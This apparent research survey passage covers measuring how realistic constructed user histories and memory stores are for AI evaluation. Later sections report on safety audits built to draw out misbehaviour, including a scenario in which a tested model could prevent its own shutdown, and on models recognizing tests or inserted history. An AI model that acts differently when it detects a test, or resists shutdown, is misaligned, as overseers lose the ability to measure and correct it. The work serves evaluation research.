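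One likely reason is that the team identifies errors by crash messages and error codes, which many failures don't produce. In one replay without a planted fault, the simulated user had asked for a logo and a banner. The agent supplied only text prompts for generating them elsewhere, and the simulated user called the result "perfect". *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) describes a related error in which simulated developers sometimes let the agent keep working where the real developer had stepped in to correct it.

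### Correcting for the labeler's mistakes

Most of these counts come from a model that labels each turn, and its mistakes can hide a real difference or create a false one. Sensitivity is the share of true corrections that the labeler marks. Specificity is the share of other turns that it correctly leaves unmarked. The observed rate combines the corrections it finds with its false alarms:

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true rate})$$

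*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for the true rate, which gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator of 1978:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose that the labeler misses more corrections in real histories than in synthetic ones:

| Histories | True rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rate |
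|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 40% | 0.70 | 0.95 | 31% |
| Synthetic | 30% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 30.5% |

The observed rate is $0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.05 \times 0.6 = 0.31$ for the real histories and $0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.05 \times 0.7 = 0.305$ for the synthetic ones. The two sets appear to match, although their true rates are 40% and 30%. The formula recovers the true rates only if testers use each set's own sensitivity. If they use the average of 0.8 for both, the corrected rates are 34.7% and 34.0%, so the sets still appear to match.

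The labeling model may detect a smaller share of corrections in real data than in generated data, because generated users often explain a problem in full sentences, while real users may just send the request again. Huang reports that the model missed some of these short repeats. On a public set of human-labeled disagreements, it found only about 45% of the disagreements.

Researchers sometimes measure a labeler's error rates on one kind of text and apply them to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a labeler's sensitivity and specificity on pairs of scientific reviews that involved AI, then used those values to correct results for pairs written by people. The paper calls this "a plausible but untested assumption". Testers would make the same assumption if they validated a labeler only on synthetic histories, which are easier to share with annotators,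 and then applied its error rates to real ones.

When corrections are rare, false alarms can outnumber them, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes for content moderation. If only 2% of turns are true corrections, a labeler with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.95 will mark 6.3% of turns as corrections, and more than three quarters of those will be false alarms. With errors that went unnoticed in the conversation, the labeler is more likely to miss them, because no complaint points to the mistake. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model judge caught only about a fifth of the defects in the conversations of deployed transaction agents, and even a reported rate of zero from a judge that weak is almost no evidence about the true rate.

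Validation needs more human labels than testers might expect. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Even in the example above, if people labeled 100 randomly chosen turns in each set, the corrected difference between real and synthetic histories would have a margin of error of about 12 points, which is too wide to detect the true difference of 10.

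The same paper discusses a more efficient method, PPI++. It starts with the share of corrections in the human-labeled sample, then adjusts that share based on the difference between the model's rate on the whole set and its rate on the sample. In the example, this would reduce the margin to about 8 points with 100 labels per set and about 5 points with 300, provided the labeled turns come from different histories. Both sets need human labels because the model's accuracy may differ between synthetic and real histories.

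## Do constructed memory stores contain realistic contradictions and outdated facts?

Nobody can yet say whether constructed memory stores are realistic in this respect, because no published study seems to report how many entries in real stores contradict each other or are out of date. The evidence on real stores comes from donated ChatGPT records, user interviews and one small deployment. Most of the other evidence below comes from constructed histories, which show the effects of such flaws but not how common they are in real stores.

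### What donated memories show

Dash and colleagues studied 2,050 ChatGPT memories and found that ChatGPT had created 96% of them without an explicit request. They searched the user messages that triggered the memories for terms such as "remember" and "save", which appeared in only 84 cases. Some requests may have used other words, but a constructed store would still be unrealistic if most of its entries followed a user's instruction.

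On average, about 84% of the words in a memory also appeared in the user's full history, which here included earlier memories. The paper describes this overlap in wording as 84% of memories being directly grounded in what users wrote. The overlap was 63% when the researchers compared each memory only with the user's messages in the same conversation. A judge model that assessed meaning, which is a better test, rated 77% of memories as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. In one weakly supported case, a user had asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana.

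These figures measure whether a memory was faithful when ChatGPT saved it. One entry recorded that a user was preparing for a job interview, which could be an accurate summary when saved but wrong a month later. Dash and colleagues did not check whether entries were still true or whether one person's entries contradicted each other.

Users notice outdated memories. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of AI companions, one participant described a companion that still treated a weeks-old cold as current. Another played a student whose grades improved over two fictional years, but the AI went back to treating the character as a poor student. The interviews can't show how often this happens.

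### Counting contradictions

The contradiction rate is the share of comparable pairs of statements that cannot both be true at the same time:

$$\text{contradiction rate} = \frac{\text{comparable pairs that cannot both be true at the same time}}{\text{all comparable pairs}}$$

Two statements are comparable if they concern the same attribute of the same person or thing. "Lives in Seattle" and "lives in Portland" are comparable, but "lives in Seattle" and "is allergic to peanuts" are not.

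The denominator matters because most pairs in a store are not comparable. A store of $n$ entries has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the 60 memories in the running example form 1,770. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of consistent pairs would report about 18 contradictions in that store even if it contained none. A real store of 32 entries, the average number of writes per person in Dash and colleagues' data, has 496 pairs and would produce about 5 false alarms. Testers who compared raw counts would conclude that the constructed store was more than three times as contradictory, although neither had any contradictions.

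Testers can avoid most false alarms by sorting entries by subject and attribute, then running the detector only on comparable pairs. If 40 of the 1,770 pairs are comparable, the expected number of false alarms falls to 0.4. Testers can also correct for the detector's errors as they would for those of a model that labels user corrections.

Counting conflicting pairs of entries can exaggerate a single problem. If five near-duplicate entries place the user in Seattle and one places them in Portland, one move accounts for five conflicting pairs. Testers should therefore report the number of separate conflicts as well as the rate of conflicting pairs.

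Many apparent contradictions are not genuine. A user's move from Seattle to Portland, for example, is a change over time, since each statement about where they live was true when they made it. *HoMe* (2026) quotes a genuine contradiction from a benchmark history, in which a user says they started reading Daniel Dennett's *Elbow Room* on March 13 and, in the same session, that they have never read any books by Dennett.

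Other conflicts arise because the statements are about different people. Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, give the example of a user whose meeting with a colleague named Alex has moved from 9:30 to 10:45. The store also holds a meeting time for another Alex. They also put all ten LoCoMo conversations into one store and asked about speakers who shared a first name with someone else. In 54% of cases, the memories placed in the prompt included a fact from a namesake's conversation.

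To tell contradictions from outdated facts, testers need to record each entry's subject, attribute and value, and the period for which the value held. Two entries contradict each other only if they have the same subject and attribute, incompatible values and overlapping periods.

They also need to record any conditions. A user can want short answers at work and long ones about history without contradicting themselves. Memory systems often lose such conditions, which can make two compatible statements look contradictory. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) audited the stores that two AI agents had written. One agent, OpenJarvis, stored proposals that applied only in limited circumstances but kept the restrictions on only 4–11% of them.

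### When an entry is stale

A stale entry is a stored statement that was true when saved but is no longer true. Age alone does not make an entry stale, because some facts, such as a user's birthplace, never change. A note that the user has a cold goes out of date within weeks.

Suppose that each fact changes at a constant rate of $\lambda$ times a year and nobody updates the store. An entry of age $t$ is then stale with probability $1-e^{-\lambda t}$. If the entries' ages range evenly from 0 to $T$ years, the stale share of the store is

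$$s = 1 - \frac{1-e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda T}.$$

If a fact changes 0.5 times a year on average and entries are 0 to 2 years old, about 37% of entries are stale, or 22 of 60. If testers wrote the whole store a month ago, the share is $1-e^{-0.5/12}$, or about 4%, which is two or three entries. If they write every entry from an invented user's current profile, none is stale. Real and constructed stores can therefore match in size and subject matter but differ greatly in how much of their content is true.

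The share of stale entries depends on how the rate of change varies between facts, as well as on the average rate. If half the facts never change and the other half change once a year on average, the overall rate is still 0.5 changes a year, but only 28% of entries are stale. The share is lower because the changeable facts often change more than once, and only the first change makes an entry stale.

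Updates reduce the stale share from $s$ to $(1-u)s$ if the memory system catches each change with probability $u$ and catching the latest change corrects the entry. In the 37% example, a system that catches half of all changes would leave about 18% of entries stale.

Outdated entries also tend to occur together, since a move to another city can invalidate stored facts about someone's commute, gym and dentist. *PACMI* (2026) tests this with 100 invented cases in which new evidence undermines a memory that supported a second, which led to a third. Testers who scatter outdated entries at random could match their average share in real stores but would miss this clustering. Some real stores are probably almost entirely up to date, while those of people who have just moved or divorced may be mostly wrong.

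The rate of 0.5 is invented, and real rates are largely unknown. The closest human data come from *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants named a new experience they had planned, listed six preferences it might affect, and rated those preferences before and after. In 17.5% of the 470 events with complete ratings, two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. This is a rate per event, and converting it to a rate per year would require knowing how often such events occur. It also covers only preferences that people thought might change, and doesn't subtract the amount that ratings move when nothing has happened.

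Researchers could measure staleness by asking people who donate their memories to mark each entry as still true, no longer true or never true. Suppose 65 people checked 2,050 entries in total, and answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.1. Those answers would be as informative as about 500 independent ones, enough to estimate a stale share of 37% to within about 4 percentage points. Looking for changes in the chat logs would take less effort but would miss stale entries, because people don't tell an assistant about every change in their lives.

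### How benchmarks plant outdated facts

In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios in which a later remark implies that an earlier statement is out of date. In some, both remarks concern the same attribute, as when a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment. In others, a change in one attribute affects another, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg.

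A model wrote each earlier statement, and a prompt called the "Logic Attacker" produced the later remark. A judge model rejected pairs in which either statement was implausible, the two did not really conflict, or the conflict was too obvious. People then reviewed and edited the results. Chao and colleagues turned both statements into conversations and placed them among unrelated sessions in histories of up to 150,000 tokens.

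Each scenario was tested with a direct question about the old fact, a request that wrongly assumed it still held, and a neutral request whose answer depended on the current situation. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro from early 2026, scored 55.2% overall. When the earlier and later remarks concerned the same attribute, it correctly answered 92% of the direct questions but correctly handled only 30% of the requests with a false assumption. When the change affected another attribute, the figures were 69% and 14%.

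These results show that a model can know a fact is outdated and still go along with a user who assumes otherwise. They don't indicate how often this would happen in deployment, because the benchmark leaves out the easier cases. Its users never announce a change, and the researchers removed other sessions that might have hinted at it. Real users sometimes say they have moved, and often mention it more than once.

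Some of the planted conflicts are also open to interpretation. A user with a broken leg will probably cycle again, so the memory of their bike commute is only temporarily out of date, and an assistant that deleted it would be wrong a few months later. Another user, settled in Portland, finds a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat. The benchmark counts this as a move away from Portland, but it could also happen on a trip.

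*HorizonBench* includes outdated preferences in slightly longer histories. Each of its 360 invented users has six months of conversation, averaging about 4,300 turns and 163,000 tokens. Each life event has a 15% chance of changing a group of related preferences, a rate Li and colleagues chose to fit their survey. The user then mentions the event but not the new preference. For example, a user who liked Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and wants direct frameworks instead. For most changed preferences, the old value is one of five possible answers.

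The survey makes the frequency of change better grounded than in most benchmarks, but its participants described new experiences they had planned for the next two weeks, while the generated histories include career changes and diagnoses. The questions are also not a random sample, because the researchers kept only the 9.4% of candidates that five models answered incorrectly without the history. Of the questions they kept, 59% concern changed preferences.

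The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. All 25 scored lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by an average of 2.7 points. The outdated preference made up 29.2% of their wrong answers, compared with the 25% expected if errors had been evenly spread. Outdated preferences therefore had a consistent but small effect, and most of the difficulty had other causes.

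How openly the user stated a change made a bigger difference. For 200 questions, Li and colleagues gave two newer models only the relevant conversations. GPT-6 Astra answered 27% correctly and Gemini 4 Argon 58%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. Testers should therefore compare how often real and invented users announce changes, as well as how often changes occur. They should also expect some changes to be ambiguous. When three people inferred the new preference for each of 60 questions, the majority chose the intended one 87% of the time.

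### What the flaws do to answers and actions

The measured benefit of handling updates depends heavily on how often facts change. In Deng and Sinchaisri's benchmark, 80% of facts change at least once. They examined the memories a system would place in the prompt, before any model answered, and counted a prompt as clean if it contained the current value and neither an outdated value nor one belonging to a namesake. Without update handling, 70.3% of prompts contained an outdated value, so at most 29.7% were clean. With update handling, 87.7% were clean.

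They then reweighted the results to represent a store in which 70% of facts never change. The clean share without update handling rose to 60.3%, while the share with it stayed at 87.7%. The advantage of update handling fell from at least 58 points to about 27, even though the system and the individual test cases were the same.

In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a single outdated statement. For 74 questions, they gave a model four statements, including the latest, correct one, then replaced an unrelated statement with an outdated version of the correct one. Accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. Every answer that became wrong gave the outdated value, even though the prompt included the rule that later statements replace earlier ones.

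The effect on personal memories may be smaller. The benchmark's updates are invented and often contradict common knowledge. For example, an earlier statement correctly credits *The Marriage of Figaro* to Pierre Beaumarchais, and a later one credits it to Thomas Kyd. The models may have answered from their training instead of the update, but training gives them no such answer for a private user's address.

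Outdated entries can also lead to wrong actions. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) tested agents on tasks that require a fact from an earlier session, such as an agreed refund amount. In the customer-support tasks, they added stale, contradictory or distracting records at rates of 10% and 30%. The only statistically significant harm was a drop of 25 percentage points in success rate, caused by stale records at the 30% rate in a system that combined a store of extracted facts with retrieval of past sessions.

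Contradictory and distracting records had small, non-significant effects, but this is weak evidence that they are harmless because each condition had only ten task sequences. If the 10% and 30% rates are shares of the store, and facts change 0.5 times a year, they correspond, by the staleness formula, to entries written over about the last 5 and 18 months, respectively. A constructed store that covers only a few weeks could therefore fail to reveal harm from outdated entries.

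Planted updates can cause failures unrelated to memory. In a separate check by Mishra and Mishra, Claude Opus 4.8 received full transcripts of the earlier sessions but completed only 75% of the tasks that depended on an updated fact. It recalled the new refund amounts but sometimes asked for a supervisor's approval, because the only evidence for them was the user's own statements. The model's caution may have been appropriate, since a user who renegotiates a refund over several sessions looks a lot like someone attempting fraud.

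### Letting the product write the store

Testers who write memories directly, whether by hand or with an automatic generator like that of Pulipaka and colleagues, also choose the flaws. The resulting memories tend to have clear sentences, neatly paired old and new values, and only the kinds of error the testers thought of. If testers instead run the product's own memory-writing process on a history, the flaws depend on how that software works.

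Memory systems can record the same change differently. Mem0 overwrites the old value, which prevents a contradiction but loses the history. In *LEDGER* (2026), Mem0 answered 27 of 93 questions about earlier dates, compared with 74 when the model received the full history. LightMem usually keeps both values. When Chao and colleagues gave LightMem the later remark in each scenario, it retrieved the matching old entry in 60.5% of cases but marked only 3.3% of those entries for an update. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, the Hermes agent kept outdated values after 27–47% of revisions.

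Automatic updates can also delete facts that are still true. Deng and Sinchaisri tested how well a simple rule and four language models decide which stored fact a new message should replace. The models detected more updates than the rule, but they sometimes replaced a valid entry because they filed a message under the wrong attribute, for example by confusing a room with a meeting. Only 56–64% of the models' prompts were clean, compared with 78% for the rule. Contradiction rates and stale shares don't measure missing entries, so testers should also check how many facts from the history never reached the store or have disappeared from it.

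Memory systems often fail to save information they should. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) ran six systems on the conversations of 20 invented users and compared what each system saved with a reference list of what it should have saved. Five of the six missed more than half of the updates. In many of these cases, the store probably had no entry rather than an outdated one, because the system had never saved the original fact. Accuracy was below 62% for all five systems whose saved entries the researchers could inspect.

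Chen and colleagues also inserted irrelevant dialogue into the same users' histories. Mem0 then saved 2,433 entries, down from 16,291, while another system, Supermemory, saved 77,134, up from 22,551. A realistic memory process can therefore produce an unrealistic store if the history it reads has too little or too much irrelevant dialogue.

Some flaws in memory stores come from software bugs that someone writing a store by hand would be unlikely to imitate. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) deployed Lita, a companion that chats in Japanese, to nine colleagues for about a month. The software was supposed to merge similar observations and assign higher confidence to those that recurred. But it compared them by splitting the text at spaces, which the Japanese entries did not contain, so two of the three memory layers never merged anything. The layer that described users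 discarded 73.6% of its observations and never raised the confidence assigned to any of them. Participants still rated Lita's memory at or above the midpoint of the scale, so their feedback would not have exposed the fault.

Running the product's process also requires realistic dates. ChatGPT's current memory process revises entries as time passes. If a tester replays 15 months of history in an afternoon with every message dated today, the resulting store will differ from one built by advancing the clock between sessions.

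The process also can't create every kind of stale entry unless the testers plan for it. Some facts about a real user change without the user mentioning it, and no memory system can update those from the conversation. Testers can reproduce this by changing some facts in the invented user's life, keeping the changes out of the history, and recording which stored entries are now wrong. The assistant cannot know the current values, so the useful test is whether it checks an old entry before relying on it for something important.

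## Can a model or a person still tell the histories apart when the measured features match?

A trained model can usually still tell real histories from synthetic ones when the measured features match, though people often can't. People's failure to tell them apart is weak evidence that the histories are alike. These findings come from customer-service chats, shopping chats and coding sessions. No published study seems to have trained a model to distinguish real long-run states from synthetic ones.

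### Matching features separately and together

Suppose half of all real histories are long, and only the long ones contain many corrections. Half of a generator's histories are also long, and half contain many corrections, but the two properties are independent.

| Kind of history | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Long, many corrections | 50% | 25% |
| Long, few corrections | 0% | 25% |
| Short, many corrections | 0% | 25% |
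| Short, few corrections | 50% | 25% |

Comparing lengths or corrections separately shows no difference between the two sets, but the total variation distance is 0.5 because each of the four rows differs by 25 percentage points. A discriminator that labels histories in the two middle rows synthetic and all others real will classify every real history and half of the synthetic ones correctly. Its accuracy is therefore 75% when the two sets are equally large.

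The mismatch can also distort a test result. If a system fails in 20% of long histories with many corrections and in 2% of all others, its real failure rate is 11%, but the synthetic set gives 6.5%.

Before generating any histories, testers can estimate how much they would miss by matching each feature separately. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes a check for dependence that compares real records with a shuffled copy of themselves. To apply it, testers would reassign the correction counts at random among the real histories. If a discriminator can tell the shuffled records from the originals, the generator has to reproduce how correction counts relate to the other features, as well as each feature on its own.

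### Training a discriminator

The full procedure is a classifier two-sample test. Testers label real histories 0 and synthetic ones 1, mix them, and split them into two parts. They train a classifier on the first part and measure its accuracy on the second. If both sets come from the same distribution, no classifier can beat chance on average, so the trained classifier's accuracy on $n$ held-out histories has mean 0.5 and standard deviation $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. With 100 held-out histories, an accuracy above about 58% is significant at the 5% level.

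If the classifier's true accuracy is $\tfrac12+\epsilon$, the probability that the test detects the difference is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n}-1.645/2}{\sqrt{1/4-\epsilon^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a true accuracy of 55%, 100 held-out histories give only a 26% chance of detection, and an 80% chance requires about 620. Histories held out for the test can't also train the classifier, so a small reference sample weakens both steps.

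A classifier can use the whole text, where it can find combinations of features that nobody thought to measure, or it can use a fixed list of features. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) trained one on 19 behavioral features of customer-service dialogues. On airline tasks, it separated real users from a standard simulator with 97.5% accuracy, relying mostly on style and pacing, such as how often users sent short messages. That simulator had not been matched to real users on those features, so the result doesn't show whether a classifier could still tell them apart after matching.

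Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) come closer to addressing that question in *ConvApparel*. They collected 4,146 shopping conversations from 897 people and compared them with the output of three simulators. The two simulators that drew on the human conversations matched their overall statistics well, but a significant realism gap remained for all three.

For long-run states, the training and test sets should again be split by person, or by invented persona for synthetic histories. Otherwise the same persona could appear in both sets, and the classifier may score well by memorizing details of that persona, such as a name or job.

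### From accuracy to distance

Accuracy has a direct link to total variation distance. Let $A$ be the set of histories that the discriminator calls real. It is right about a share $P(A)$ of real histories and a share $1-Q(A)$ of synthetic ones. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is

$$a = \tfrac12 P(A) + \tfrac12\big(1-Q(A)\big), \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(A)-Q(A) = 2a-1.$$

Total variation distance is at least as large as this difference for any set $A$, so

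$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \ge 2a-1.$$

The two sides are equal for the best possible discriminator. In the example above, an accuracy of 75% gives exactly 0.5.

A discriminator can also score well by luck. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, subtract a margin for this. If the discriminator is right about a share $a_R$ of $m$ real histories and $a_S$ of $n$ synthetic ones, then with about 95% confidence

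$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \ge a_R + a_S - 1 - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{a_R(1-a_R)}{m}+\frac{a_S(1-a_S)}{n}}.$$

With 100 histories per side and 75% of each correct, testers can claim a distance of at least 0.40.

A discriminator's accuracy gives only a lower bound on the distance between the two distributions. At 50% accuracy, that bound is 0, which holds for any two distributions. Even with enough data, the discriminator may have missed a difference because it relied on the wrong features.

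Michel and Näf show how a discriminator can miss a rare difference even with plenty of data. They drew 10,000 records from each of two distributions that were identical, except that 1% of the second came from a different distribution. At the usual cutoff of 50%, the classifier did no better than chance. At a cutoff of 70%, it flagged only 88 records, but 75 of them came from the second distribution, a split that would almost never occur by chance. If a generator never produces 1% of real histories, the effect on a failure rate of 10% is small, but testers could miss every case of a failure that occurs once in a thousand.

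A discriminator also can't detect differences that appear only under new conditions. Meshi and colleagues point out that a simulator may imitate conversations with one assistant convincingly but react unrealistically to another, so they had people shop with both a good recommender and a deliberately bad one.

### When people can't tell but a classifier can

Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, gave the same kind of data to people and to classifiers. They trained small language models on about 88,000 technical-support conversations between people at a telecommunications company, then had each model write conversations by playing both customer and agent. Sixteen volunteers chose the more realistic conversation from each pair they were shown. Real conversations scored 1111 on the Elo scale used in chess, and those from the best simulator, a version of Qwen2.5,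 scored 1103.

A trained classifier told the same simulator's conversations from real ones with 97.7% accuracy, which implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.95. The near tie among the volunteers comes from only 333 votes across five sources, but they would have needed to do far better than chance to match the classifier. They had read a short guide with a few examples, while the classifier had learned the simulator's patterns from labeled data. *DIAL* (2025) reports that human judgments of realism vary widely and depend on familiarity with a simulator's quirks.

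Whole conversations were much easier to classify than single messages. When the Qwen model wrote only one customer message within a real conversation, accuracy fell to 77.9%. Part of the difference arises because the simulated agent's messages can also reveal that a whole conversation is synthetic. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* had to remove the assistant's turns before training its discriminators, because the assistants' style alone made every simulated conversation recognizable.

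*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that any difference between human and machine text, however slight, becomes detectable with enough independent samples. Suppose some habit appears in 60% of real turns and 40% of synthetic ones. A guess from one turn is right 60% of the time. Counting the habit over 20 independent turns raises this to about 81%, and over 200 turns to 99.8%. Turns in one history are not independent, so the real increase is slower. But a discriminator given a 200-turn history may still approach perfect accuracy, even if each synthetic turn closely resembles a real one.

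Researchers often cite human judges' failure to tell simulated users from real ones as evidence of realism. In a blind study for *PersonaForge* (2026), judges were 51.6% accurate and agreed with each other no more than chance would predict. The reported p-value of 0.90 implies about 64 judgments, too few to rule out a true accuracy of 60%. In *SWE-Together*, four annotators compared 156 pairs of coding sessions and mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of 312 judgments. The 95% interval for that rate is 40.5% to 51.6%, so their true accuracy could be almost 60%. The interval should probably be wider, because the pairs came from only 52 tasks.

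Style similarity scores can't replace a test of whether a judge can tell a simulator from people. In *MIMESIS* (2026), leading commercial models scored higher than the paper's own simulator on similarity to human writing style, but a judge found the paper's simulator harder to tell from people.

### Why a pairwise score needs another formula

Showing a judge two histories at once makes the task easier, so the success rate can't be used as $a$ in the formula $2a-1$ for total variation distance. Suppose that half of the real histories contain an unmistakable sign of being real, half of the synthetic ones contain an unmistakable sign of being synthetic, and the rest can't be told apart. The total variation distance is 0.5. A judge who sees one history at a time recognizes half of them and guesses on the others, for an accuracy of 75%. A judge who sees one of each needs a sign in only one of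 them. Neither has a sign in a quarter of pairs, and the judge guesses right on half of those, for an accuracy of $75\% + 12.5\% = 87.5\%$. The formula would then give a distance of 0.75 instead of 0.5.

*Decoding the AI Pen* (2024), a survey of methods for detecting machine-written text, gives a limit that does apply to pairs. A detector's chance of scoring a random human text above a random machine text is at most $\tfrac12+\mathrm{TV}-\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}^2$. The realism win rate $w$ is the share of pairs in which the judge wrongly picks the test transcript as more realistic, so the judge's success rate is $1-w$. Rearranging gives

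$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \ge 1-\sqrt{2w} \qquad \text{for } w \le \tfrac12.$$

If pairs are drawn at random from the two sets, a win rate of 5% implies a distance of at least 0.68, and a win rate of 33% implies a distance of at least 0.19. A win rate of 50% is again consistent with any distance.

A win rate above 50% is no better than 50%, because it means the judge can tell the two kinds of transcript apart but labels them backwards. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, report one experiment in which the win rate rose from 66% to 83% with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. At 83%, Haiku separates the transcripts quite reliably, since reversing its answers would make them right 83% of the time.

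### Realism win rates in audits

Safety researchers use the win rate because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) applied it to Petri, an open-source tool in which an auditor model plays the user, simulates tool results and tries to draw out misbehavior. They ran 50 audits across five scenarios. In each audit, the tested model had to fix a bug without changing the tests, one of which was impossible to pass. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compared every audit with 25 real coding sessions, all from Kissane's work.

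The average win rate was 4.6% when the auditor invented everything. It rose to 32.8% when the auditor could use real system prompts (a developer's standing instructions), tool definitions and code. The judge also called the audits "too clean" less often.

In another audit, the tested model learned that a newer version was about to replace it and could prevent its own shutdown. Adding real materials to this implausible scenario left the win rate near 0%. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3%. The judge's choices also depend partly on what a transcript is about, regardless of how it was produced. When Kissane and colleagues had the judge compare real transcripts with each other, it tended to pick harmful WildChat conversations as the tests. A constructed history about a crisis may therefore score badly because crises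 are rare.

In a companion experiment on flattery, the auditor could use a model exposed to many real WildChat prompts. This raised the win rate of the opening message from 23% to 47% but did not improve the win rate of full transcripts. The judge still flagged harmful subject matter and stories that unfolded too neatly. Making each turn more realistic may therefore not be enough to make a whole history realistic.

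The win rate depends partly on the order in which transcripts are shown, and it can disagree with scores given to each transcript separately. Menon had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 compare ten audits with ten WildChat transcripts in both orders. Sonnet picked the audit as more realistic 30 to 43 percentage points more often when the audit came second. For Opus, the difference was 7 to 9 points. Menon also had the models score each transcript separately. No audit had a higher average score than any real transcript, which predicts a win rate of 0%. The paired comparisons gave win rates of 28–45% for Sonnet and 4–7% for Opus, even after averaging over both orders.

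Position bias explains part of this inflation. A judge that automatically picks the second transcript in 40% of pairs, and is always right otherwise, will give audits a 20% win rate when the orders are balanced. Balancing makes audits comparable but doesn't remove the inflation. Kissane and colleagues used the same judge, so their 32.8% probably overstates how realistic the audits were. The increase from 4.6% is better evidence because the same judge produced both figures. In a pilot on other audits built with real materials, Menon found that Opus never mistook the audit for the real transcript in 50 comparisons, even when the audit was in the favorable position.

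### Real software and real beginnings

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried two ways of making audits more realistic. In critique refinement, the auditor drafts four versions of each message or tool result. A copy of the tested model criticizes them, and the auditor revises each draft twice. The copy then chooses the version most like real use. The other method runs the tested model inside the software that developers actually use, such as Claude Code, so that it receives the genuine instructions and tool descriptions. These are the win rates, with each tested model acting as its own judge:

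| Tested model | Mixed scenarios, ordinary audit | With critique refinement | Coding scenarios, ordinary audit | With real software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

With real software, only the improvements for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. The gains from refinement may also be partly specific to the judge, because the same model chose the most realistic drafts and later judged the finished audits. Lopez-Paz and Oquab warn that a discriminator trained alongside a generator may become specialized in detecting that generator's flaws, and recommend training a new one for the final test.

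Ahlqvist and colleagues also held the task fixed by starting audits with the first message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions, then compared each result with the original session. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither method alone raised the win rate to 20%, so most of the difference remained even when the task matched.

Starting from a real session works much better. Lim and Neo's continuations, described earlier, had almost the same win rate as the original coding sessions. The originals are the important control because they show how this judge treats transcripts known to be real. Lim and Neo report a 95% confidence interval of −4.0 to +1.5 percentage points for the difference, so the continuations pass an equivalence test with a five-point margin. Cutting both transcripts to the same length hardly changed the result (44% and 45%).

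Much of each transcript is real, which makes the match less surprising. The 100 sessions had a median of eight turns, and the auditor added at most three exchanges. The comparison used only ten of those sessions, and differences between those ten accounted for 92% of the variation in win rates. The same DeepSeek model served as auditor and judge, so its judgments may have been biased in favor of its own writing. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite OpenAI work that applies a similar approach to production conversations. In that work, models suspected a test about as rarely as they did in ordinary traffic.

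### When the tested model recognizes a foreign past

A continuation that looks real to a judge can still look wrong to the tested model. All of Lim and Neo's sessions came from Claude Code, but none of the three models they tested was a Claude model. Each model therefore saw another model's work presented as its own, as happens with most constructed histories, and the researchers did not measure whether the models detected this.

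Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognize inserted text they didn't write in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They asked a model harmless questions, such as whether it prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept the ones it answered consistently. They then inserted text in which the model appeared to prefer the opposite. When asked afterward, Claude Opus 4.5 recognized 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on the method, and never disowned its own text.

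Models can also stop following text inserted into their history without recognizing that it was inserted. When the insertion was a complete earlier reply, as in a constructed history, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference in 28% of trials while still accepting the reply as its own. Whether it recognized an insertion depended mainly on style, while whether it returned to its own view depended mainly on whether the inserted reply contradicted that view. A constructed history in which the assistant behaves out of character may therefore influence the tested model less than a real one would.

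Some clues were invisible in an ordinary transcript. In one experiment, the testing software added hidden formatting tags to another model's messages when it reloaded them. Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a sign that the messages were not its own, and removing them substantially changed how often it disowned the text. A list of turns, topics and corrections would not include such tags, so testers have to inspect the exact input the model receives to find them.

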